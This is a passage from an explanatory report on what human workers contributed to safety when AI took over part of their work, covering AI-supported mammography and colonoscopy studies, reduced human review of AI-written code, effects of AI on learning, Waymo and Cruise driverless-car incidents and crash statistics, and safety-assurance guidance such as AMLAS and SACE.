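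*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found, false alarms and workload for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

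| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

In a large randomised trial, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. This is strong evidence that the new arrangement finds more cancers than the old one.

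We can roughly estimate how many cancers were missed because lower-scoring mammograms had no second reader. At 0.44 cancers per 1,000, second readers would have added about 23 cancers in a group of this size. In earlier studies of the same software, the mammograms that scored 10 included 87–90% of the cancers that screening found, but only 45% of interval cancers. If the 23 resembled ordinary screening cancers, dropping the second reading for lower scores would miss only two or three of them. If they were as hard to see as interval cancers, it would miss about 13. The AI-supported group still had 76 more cancers detected, so the software added far more detections than were lost by dropping the second reading.

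The result for interval cancers is less clear. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and they did. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%. The trial doesn't establish a reduction, because the confidence interval also includes an 18% increase.

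The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer were diagnosed during the two years of follow-up. Randomisation should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, so most of the extra ones would probably have been found after follow-up ended, or never. Finding them early can save lives if they are dangerous, but leads to needless treatment if they would never have caused harm. The extra cancers were mostly small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which is reassuring. But the rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% partly reflects these additional diagnoses, so it overstates how many interval cancers the AI prevented.

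Hernström and colleagues report that, against the overall trend, radiologists found fewer invasive lobular cancers with AI (31) than without it (40). These cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram and are more likely than the most common type to appear between screenings. The difference could easily be chance, and an earlier study doesn't support the idea that the software gives lobular cancers low scores. It is still worth monitoring because a better total can hide a worse result for one kind of error, as it did with the invented classifier.

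### What the radiologists still did

The Swedish results also depended on radiologists disagreeing with the software. They had instructions to recall every woman whose mammogram scored in roughly the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women. Recalling all of them would have added about 400 recalls, most of them presumably false alarms. A hospital that adopted the software and later pressed its radiologists to follow the scores more closely could lose this benefit without changing the software.

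The trial wasn't designed to measure deskilling, and the way it assigned mammograms may have helped prevent it. Before each session the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read, so they kept reading without AI about half the time. Radiologists in a hospital that used AI for every patient would not get that practice.

The same radiologists worked in both groups, so any deskilling would have made the AI look better by comparison. There is no clear sign that this happened. Standard reading found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 among the first 80,000 or so women in the trial and, by subtraction, about 4.6 per 1,000 among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

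It is also unclear how well the results would apply elsewhere. All 16 radiologists worked at one unit, most were experienced, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. The trial used one AI product and one make of X-ray machine. Two other studies, in Sweden and Hungary, added AI to screening in different ways and found only 4–5% more cancers. The size of the benefit may therefore depend a good deal on how a hospital arranges the work, as well as on the software.

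Averages can also hide differences between readers. In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without an older kind of computer aid. They used regression to estimate how the aid changed each reader's chance of a correct decision, given the reader's ability and the difficulty of the case. The aid helped weaker readers with easier cancers, but the strongest readers did worse with it on difficult cancers.

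The older software was much less accurate than today's, and the readers knew they were in a study, so the effect may be a different size now. But the pattern fits what we know about automation bias, since a strong reader has more correct judgements to abandon when the software misses something. A hospital that looked only at its readers' average performance could miss the harm, particularly if it relied on its strongest readers for the hardest cases.

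### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The evidence for deskilling in medicine comes mainly from a Polish before-and-after study of colonoscopy, which Budzyń and colleagues published in 2025. Doctors working without AI found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before their centres introduced the technology and in 22.4% afterwards. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives these figures, which cover 1,443 unaided examinations by 19 doctors.

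If the examinations were split about evenly between the two periods, the 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from about 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points. Chance alone therefore probably doesn't explain the fall, though the calculation ignores the fact that examinations by the same doctor aren't independent.

The study was observational, so the fall could have causes other than a loss of skill, such as seasonal variation or a different mix of patients. The doctors may also have had more examinations to fit into each day and inspected each bowel more quickly. If doctors chose which patients to examine with AI, that could account for the fall, but only if they were quite selective. If they used AI for half their patients and kept all their skill, the patients they chose for AI would need a detection rate about 12 percentage points higher than the others to explain the whole fall. A gap that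 large is possible.

The researchers adjusted for some characteristics of the patients, but these didn't explain the fall. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.69, whereas the raw percentages give about 0.73, so the adjustment made the fall look slightly larger. The researchers couldn't adjust for reasons that nobody recorded, such as a doctor's hunch about a patient.

The AI could plausibly have caused it. Pedersen and colleagues, who ran the Norwegian trial with 13 doctors, cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when the software was on. A doctor who got used to searching less might keep doing so with the software off.

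The Norwegian trial, the closest thing to a replication in 2026, found no lasting change in doctors' detection without AI. The benefit of using AI depended on experience. Inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before using the AI and 39.5% while using it. Experienced doctors had no measurable gain, with 28.3% before and 26.7% during.

After the researchers removed the AI, the inexperienced doctors' rate was 36.3%, compared with 31.9% originally, but this apparent improvement came from a change in who did the examinations. Three of these seven doctors did few examinations in that phase, and all three had started with below-average rates. If each doctor had done the same share of the examinations as in the first phase, the final rate would have been about 30%. A similar shift in who does the examinations could just as easily hide a loss of skill. Of the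 13 doctors in the study, six found fewer polyps at the end than at the start, five found more and two stayed about the same.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest why the two studies differ. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any deskilling might therefore wear off once doctors work without AI for a while. This would help a hospital that stopped using AI permanently, but it would be less help if the system failed suddenly, because the doctors would have no time to readjust. The Polish comparison is closer to a sudden failure.

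Other studies are more encouraging, though weaker. Pedersen and colleagues cite one that followed doctors for three years and found that unaided detection held steady after their hospital introduced AI, but ordinary learning over that time could have offset a loss of skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that doctors who had trained with AI did better unaided work than those who had trained without it. Their study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the result.

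AI usually helps while it is on. The review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that randomised trials consistently find that doctors detect more precancerous growths with AI, particularly very small ones, but that nobody yet knows whether this prevents cancer deaths.

### Code that fewer people read

In most software companies, a programmer who wants to change the code opens a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can read, question and approve before someone merges it into the product. The reviewer is a barrier against defects. Review also spreads knowledge, because afterwards at least two people understand the change.

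*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

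| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. Other things at the company changed in the same months, so the researchers more cautiously estimate that AI itself raised a developer's output by a factor of 1.46. Even that figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI.

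The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. By these figures, humans reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before and commented on about 1.7 times as many. But the number that no human reviewed grew roughly ninefold, because their share of the growing total rose from 11% to 32%. Humans approved about half of all pull requests without commenting, both before and after.

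Reviewers were no more careless with AI-written changes than with human-written ones. When the researchers compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones got about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. Human attention declined across the whole company, which a comparison of AI-written and human-written changes would not reveal.

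### What a flat revert rate shows

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, stayed flat or fell slightly. It might have risen if weaker review had let more bad code through. He and colleagues take the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out other downsides.

The revert rate can't support a much stronger conclusion than that. People revert a change only if it has a serious defect, reviewers miss the defect, and someone later notices it and decides to undo the change. The revert rate is roughly the product of these three rates. Suppose 4% of changes have a serious defect, reviewers miss half of those, and people later revert half of the ones missed. The revert rate is then 1%. Now suppose reviewers miss three-quarters, and people revert only a third of the ones missed because fewer of them know the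 code. The revert rate is still 1%, but 3% of changes now enter the product with a serious defect instead of 2%. With 3.1 times as many changes, the number of serious defects entering the product has more than quadrupled.

These numbers are made up, and the real situation could be better than in this example. AI may write code with fewer defects, or the automated reviewers may catch what people used to catch. A flat revert rate is consistent with either, but like the invented nurse's falling error count, it also depends on how hard people look for problems.

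Programmers also often fix a defect with a new change instead of undoing the change that caused it. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes at the same level of AI use. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old defects or new ones. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the one or two weeks after merging an AI-written change, but the researchers couldn't check whether a fix touched the same files. The study also had no data on outages, security holes or how hard the code will be to maintain.

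The company was unusually keen on AI and set no limit on spending for AI tools, so other companies may differ. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds a similar decline in public code, where people left fewer comments per thousand lines on both AI-written and other changes. AI-written changes were also less likely to get a human review, typically by about 8 percentage points. This gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very productive AI users may account for much of it.

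Two studies of open-source projects seem to give conflicting results on how often people skip review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents in popular projects. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the typical project merged almost nothing without review, whether a person or an agent had written it. This is probably partly because the first study pools all the pull requests, so a few very active projects can dominate the total, while the second takes the median of the projects' rates. People may also have reviewed some changes without leaving a record.

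In projects that merged changes without review, people seemed to choose which ones to leave unreviewed. They did not review 69% of agents' changes to tests, but skipped review for only 25% of agents' bug fixes. This is a sensible way to use limited attention if the riskiest changes are the ones that look risky.

### Do programmers learn less with AI?

Reviewers need to understand code well enough to see what is wrong with it, and programmers have traditionally learned this by writing code. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned professional software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and didn't finish the task significantly faster. Because assignment was random, the lower scores are good evidence that AI reduced learning in this task. A quiz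 soon after a single task doesn't show what happens over a year of work, when a programmer has many chances to fill the gaps.

Engineers who stayed engaged with the problem learned more than those who handed it over to the AI. But the engineers chose how to work, so those who stayed engaged may already have been more able or more interested.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found the opposite overall effect among students. One study session without AI raised scores by 1.02 standard deviations, and students with access to AI gained about a quarter more on a test taken without it. A smaller gain remained a week later. The review of skill formation reports that the gains went mainly to students who asked the AI to explain concepts, while those who used it to generate text lost their advantage when they no longer had it. The review also describes trials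 with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved immediate results but harmed later work without it, mostly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

AI can probably help or hinder learning, depending on whether people use it as a tutor or a substitute. Employers could easily miss which is happening, because both uses can produce good work at the time. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) gives a small example with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items correctly per minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. Their scores while using AI also overstated how well they would do alone. Participants chose whether to ask for help, so some of the gap between the groups may have existed from the start.

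Tests taken without AI may identify people who have kept learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice patterns suggested reliance on AI tended to improve more slowly, except among those on the rosters of two major contests. The researchers think the contests select people who use AI alongside practice and screen out those who use it in place of practice. This is a correlation, and strong programmers may improve regardless of the tools they use.

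### Better together and worse alone

A hospital can find more disease with a machine while its doctors become worse at working without it. Suppose that after a clinic introduced AI, the share of examinations in which its doctors found growths rose by 7.6 percentage points with the AI on, as for the inexperienced Norwegians, and fell by 6 points with it off, as for the Polish doctors. The clinic would find more overall than before if it used the AI in more than about 44% of examinations. This is only an illustration, because the two studies counted slightly different growths. But if the clinic's doctors resembled the experienced Norwegians, who gained nothing from the AI, no amount of use would make up for a loss of unaided skill.

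A more basic difference between the Swedish trial and the software company is that a radiologist still looked at every mammogram, while no human reviewed about a third of the company's changes by the end. In Sweden, the software assigned a second reader to the cases most likely to need one. At the company, the attention that the remaining changes received depended in large part on the growing volume of work. The Swedish researchers also waited two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. The company has no similar count of the defects that reached its customers, so it can't tell whether its automated reviewers are making up for the lost human review. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the amount and thoroughness of human review, decide in advance which changes may go without it, and keep track of the code that people no longer read.

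Even a company that did all this would still depend on reviewers who learned their trade before AI wrote most of the code. If junior programmers now learn less because they hand work to AI, the effect on review may take years to appear, and the records that He and colleagues studied cover only 28 months.

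## What changed for safety when cars ran without drivers?

The radiologists and programmers in the last section still did part of the work. Uber's test car in Tempe had an operator who was supposed to watch the road, but a driverless taxi has nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, according to both its own figures and independent researchers. But driverless cars have failed at some things that most drivers do without much thought.

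### What a driver does besides steering and braking

Sorted by the six types from the first section, a taxi driver's other safety contributions might include these:

| What the driver does | Type | Do traffic rules cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Realises that someone may be under the car, and keeps still | Noticing, recovering | Hardly |
| Stays stopped for a school bus while children get on or off | Anticipating | Yes |
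| Makes room for a fire engine | Adapting | Yes, but not how to do it on a blocked street |
| Follows a police officer's gestures instead of the lights | Adapting | Yes, though officers' gestures vary |
| Works out with other drivers who goes first when the signals are dead | Adapting, informing others | In outline |
| Calls for help after a crash and looks after the injured | Recovering, informing others | In outline |

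The German researchers compiled their list of train drivers' tasks from the railway's rules. Using the same method with traffic rules would produce most of the rows in this table, but would probably miss the first.

### A pedestrian under the car

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was waiting at a red light in San Francisco beside a human-driven Nissan. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reconstructs what happened next. The Nissan hit a pedestrian in its own lane, and its driver braked only after the impact. The Cruise car's front wheel then ran over the pedestrian, leaving her underneath the car. The Cruise car never exceeded 19.1 mph on a street with a 25 mph limit.

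The Cruise robotaxi then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet and stopped with a rear wheel on her legs. She survived with severe injuries. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) reports that the software failed to detect her while the car was dragging her, even though her legs were partly in view of one of its cameras. The paper relies on a partly redacted review that Cruise commissioned.

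Most drivers would know, without seeing her legs, that a person who has just gone down in front of the car and hasn't reappeared is probably underneath it. A task analysis of driving from one address to another could easily miss this knowledge, because the analyst would be thinking about the journey. Critical decision interviews with drivers who had hit someone would be more likely to reveal it.

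*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* argues that Cruise would have avoided the dragging if its cars had waited for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian, or if a safety driver had been on board. It also finds that the car had several ways to avoid hitting the pedestrian, so the lack of human judgement was only part of the failure. Amid allegations that it had withheld crucial information from regulators, Cruise withdrew its cars from the road in the following weeks, which removed the danger but did not restore what a human operator would have contributed to safety.

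### Cars that stopped for the school bus and then drove on

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, began investigating media reports that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped bus.

Waymo explained the fault two months later in a recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software is meant to keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses. In August 2025 Waymo released a new version that predicted other road users' behavior differently. With this version, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the road.

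An inventory of drivers' contributions would have listed both staying stopped for a school bus and making room for priority vehicles. It might not have recorded which comes first when they conflict, because drivers rarely have to think about it. A list drawn up before launch would also not have been enough by itself, because the features had been in the software before August without causing this behaviour. Waymo needed to retest each contribution whenever it changed the software.

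Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and every affected car had new software by 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault. The speed of the correction is one advantage of machines, since nobody could correct a bad habit in 3,000 human drivers in eight weeks.

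The incidents continued, however. The Austin school district had documented 19 by late November and asked Waymo not to operate while school buses were picking up and dropping off children. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the count was 23 by late January. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

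Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it.

Waymo has said it is confident that its cars do better around school buses than people do. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes the company's safety chief as saying that human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 school bus violations a year. Waymo may be right, but Austin has many more human drivers than Waymo cars. A fair comparison would need to account for how often each group encountered a stopped school bus.

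A car that stops and then moves off may also be more dangerous than one that never stops, because a child can take a stopped car as a sign that it's safe to cross. In one of the Austin cases, the car paused and then drove on while a student was crossing. In coactive design terms, the car wasn't predictable. Atlanta's school district, which had recorded nine violations, urged its bus drivers to take extra care when they saw a Waymo near a stop, so some of the work of protecting the children passed to the drivers.

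### A city without traffic lights

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic signals went dark. When signals are out, human drivers watch one another, edge forward and wave each other through. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of Waymo's cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

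Waymo had planned for traffic signals that go dark. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the software treats them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, but that a car may first ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up. Waymo acknowledges that the resulting delays added to the congestion in some places. It eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over.

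An inventory would have marked this contribution "moved" because a person would receive the cue, but the strict definition also requires that the person has time to act. Waymo says its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller power cuts, so it would have passed a test with a few cars. It needed a test of whether staff could respond in time when hundreds of junctions failed at once.

Waymo's main remedy was to send its cars information about regional power cuts so they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This returns more of the decisions from remote staff to the software. The change is sensible if the staff were nearly always confirming what the software would have done anyway, but risky if they were catching mistakes. Waymo could find out by checking how often its staff told a car to wait and whether they were right.

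The company also says it has trained more than 25,000 police officers, firefighters and other emergency workers to deal with its cars. A driver who hears a siren moves out of the way, but if an empty car is blocking firefighters, they may need to know how to get it moved. Training helps them do that, though it also gives them another task during an emergency.

### What remote staff can and can't put back

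In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives information or advice to a driverless car, which continues to drive itself. This can restore part of what a driver contributes, including some help after a crash. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near her school in Santa Monica, California. A remote agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The child had minor injuries. Had she been bleeding badly, the agent could not have given first aid, such as pressing on the wound.

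An agent can also get the answer wrong. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin eleven days before the Santa Monica collision. A school bus had stopped with its red lights flashing and stop arms out, and an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

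Six vehicles passed the bus, and the other five were ordinary passenger vehicles, so human drivers made this error too. The software had correctly stopped, but the remote agent's reply sent the car past the bus. The NTSB hasn't yet said why the agent got it wrong. A driver at the scene would have had the whole approach to notice the bus and the waiting children, whereas an agent joins partway through and sees only what the cameras show. One possible safeguard would be to require a second person's answer whenever a reply would send the car past something it had stopped for.

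Remote staff face a harder problem when the software doesn't detect that anything is wrong, because an agent who waits for questions will miss the cases where the car doesn't send one. The invented pharmacist who sees only the orders that the classifier flags has the same problem. In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it (*Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway*, 2026). A driver unsure of the depth could refuse to go on. As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted where or when its cars operate, which avoids the hazard but doesn't give the car a driver's judgement.

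The power cut showed that cars can send questions faster than agents can answer them. Suppose a company has 12 agents and each question takes 30 seconds, so they can answer 24 a minute. On an ordinary evening the cars send 12 questions a minute and rarely wait long. If a power cut raises this to 30 a minute, the queue grows by six a minute. After 20 minutes, 120 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait five minutes for an agent. The waiting cars block junctions, which may lead other cars to send questions too.

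These figures are invented, but any company that shares a few agents among many cars has the same problem when something affects the whole city. Ordinary taxis don't, because each has its own driver. The company could pay for agents who are idle most of the time, or make sure a car that gets no answer can at least leave the junction safely. Even with enough agents, the software has to act alone when a car is about to hit someone, because an answer that arrives a few seconds late can't prevent the collision.

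### Crashes per million miles

The evidence in favour of driverless cars is strong. Waymo publishes a comparison of its crash rates with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, the comparison covered 271.3 million driverless miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts crashes regardless of who caused them.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
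|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag went off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The first row corresponds to about 183 injury crashes, where average drivers would have had about 1,024. If crashes happen at random, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.58 to 0.78 per million miles for Waymo's rate and about 79% to 85% for the reduction. The last row is based on only about three crashes, compared with 58 expected for average drivers, so the interval for its reduction is wider, at about 85% to 99%. Neither interval for the reduction includes the uncertainty in the human benchmark.

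Waymo's researchers built the benchmark from police-reported crashes and total miles driven in the same areas. They included only passenger vehicles and excluded freeways. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because a busy centre has more crashes per mile than a quiet suburb.

The researchers also raised the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes nationwide that are not reported to the police. This adjustment makes Waymo compare more favorably with human drivers, and the share of unreported crashes may differ from city to city. Without the adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%, which is still large. The researchers made no such adjustment for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

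A peer-reviewed study of fewer miles also found fewer crashes. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks for eleven types of crash. According to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. In the newer data, Waymo had 15 injury crashes of that type, compared with an expected 404, and seven injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93.

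The improvement was smallest for rear-end crashes. Waymo had 88 of these with injuries, almost half its total, compared with an expected 169. Other drivers may have been at fault in many of them, but Waymo's cars could still have contributed, because a car that brakes where a person wouldn't can surprise the driver behind. The counts don't show how often that happened.

All of this evidence comes from Waymo, but *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. The institute's researchers read federal crash reports and judged which crashes a person would normally have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*.

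The researchers kept only 22% of the 736 reports they assessed, so their judgement about which crashes to count strongly affects the result. But even if they had wrongly excluded half of Waymo's reportable crashes, its true rate would be 2.56, still 37% below the human rate.

The results also varied by city. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* gives crash rates 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco, but that figure counts only injury crashes, uses a different benchmark and includes more recent driving. The gap between the two San Francisco figures is a good reason not to rely on any single percentage.

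Critics also point out that driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people are there to be hurt (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This must lower the injury rate somewhat, but it can't explain most of the reduction, because an empty car can still hurt pedestrians, and injury crashes involving them fell by 93%.

Another objection, from Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), is that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average car on the road mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. An insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles tested this by also comparing Waymo with the newest human-driven cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars.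 Modern safety equipment therefore seems to explain little of the difference.

None of these studies shows that driverless cars in general are safer. The IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because other companies don't have to disclose comparable mileage. IIHS president David Harkey also said the current system for collecting data isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### How both can be true

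According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that dashboards of aggregate figures can work as public relations and play down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. This can happen even when the figures are accurate. Suppose ten of Waymo's 183 injury crashes happened only because the car lacked something a driver would have contributed. Preventing all ten would raise the reduction in injury crashes from 82% to 83%. A specific weakness can therefore persist for years while the total looks excellent, because the software prevents so many ordinary crashes caused by people who are drunk, tired or looking away.

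The crash total leaves out failures that aren't crashes, such as passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone or blocking a fire engine. Waymo also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed, as when a stalled Waymo leads two other cars to collide. It does this to keep the comparison fair, because police data leave out human drivers in the same position.

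Counting crashes can also hide how a car behaves after the impact. If a car hits a pedestrian and then drags her 20 feet, that counts as one injury crash, just as it would if the car had stopped after hitting her. A count of serious injuries may not separate the two cases either, since the first impact alone can cause a serious injury.

The collision in Santa Monica shows how a comparison between a driverless car and a human driver can leave out something the human contributes to safety. Waymo says that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before it hit the child, and that in its peer-reviewed model a fully attentive driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If the model is right, the car's reactions probably spared her a worse injury. But the comparison starts when she appeared and assumes the driver was already going at 17 mph. The collision happened near a school, with other children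 and a crossing guard nearby, and a careful driver might have slowed down before she appeared. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools at such times.

Even with these problems, Waymo's cars are very probably safer overall than the average driver on the streets where they have driven. Waymo estimates that they avoided 841 injury crashes, and a city that banned them because of how they behave around school buses would probably have more injuries. But Waymo doesn't have to give up low crash rates to supply the safety contributions that human drivers made, since a car can both brake quickly and stay stopped for a school bus.

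Regulators need more than crash counts to find out whether its cars do both. The IIHS has called for a national system for reporting automated vehicles' crashes and mileage, which would make crash rates easier to check. That system could also record how many stopped school buses the cars met and how many they passed, how long they blocked emergency vehicles, and how long they waited for remote staff to answer.

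## Do standards and laws require a check of what the human contributed?

Crash and incident reports only help once a system is in use. Regulators could also require developers to find out beforehand what the replaced person did for safety. Most existing rules and guidance call only for the new system to perform as well as a person, or for someone to oversee it. The closest existing requirement is in nuclear power, where the US regulator reviews changes to what operators must do, but it designed that review mainly for cases where people take over from machines.

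### Guidance for developers

Developers who need to show that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting often write a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. Researchers at the University of York have written two widely applicable guides to writing one. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) covers a single machine-learning component, such as the invented hospital's classifier. Under this guide, developers start with the safety requirements for the whole system, work out which of them the component must meet, and then gather evidence about its data, training, testing and deployment.

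AMLAS mentions people in a note on how developers allocate requirements: "The contribution of the human as part of the broader system should be considered." The examples are a person who oversees the component and one who takes over when it fails, so the note is about people who remain in the system. A developer could follow it without asking what the pharmacist used to tell the nurse. The note is also not a requirement, because AMLAS marks requirements with "shall" and uses notes and examples only to clarify.

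The note could even lead developers to let the classifier miss a few more errors, on the grounds that the nurse catches 70% of errors. At the invented hospital this would be a mistake, because the nurse and the classifier tend to miss the same unusual errors.

AMLAS also allows a comparison with human performance. Developers can base the standard on an existing system, and in an example about cancer screening, the required detection and false-alarm rates take account of what human experts achieve. The invented classifier would probably pass such a test, with 80 misses to the pharmacist's 100. The rest of the process wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the safety argument for the component rests on the assumption that somebody has already defined its safety requirements correctly. If the hospital's own analysis left out the pharmacist's notes, the developers could complete all 17 activities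 in the guide without noticing the omission.

The York group's other guide, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), covers whole systems, such as a driverless vehicle. It sets out 31 activities, none of which is to list what a replaced operator did. The main claim in a SACE safety case is that the system is "sufficiently safe throughout its entire operational life". But the guide covers only the work developers do before deployment, and it assumes that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" already exists.

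The SACE researchers are wary of using human performance to supply that definition. People may tolerate a different level of risk from an autonomous system, so a direct comparison "may not be an effective way to judge sufficiency". That is a fair concern about how safe a system should be overall, but comparing it with a person is still useful for finding what is missing. Even if the public insisted that driverless cars be ten times safer than people, a developer would want to know that its cars sometimes drive on when a human driver would stay stopped for a school bus.

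An inventory would fit into SACE quite easily. Developers must show that their list of hazardous scenarios is complete and correct, which would be hard to argue convincingly without asking drivers what they deal with.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (2022), a British-based professional network, instead lists objectives for developers to meet. Fourteen of them cover the finished vehicle or application, and none includes listing the roles that people used to fill. The closest is an objective about faults. In discussing it, the club points out that existing systems often need a person to step in when several things fail together, and that autonomy may leave the machine to handle more of these cases alone. A developer who took this seriously would have to ask what people do in such emergencies.

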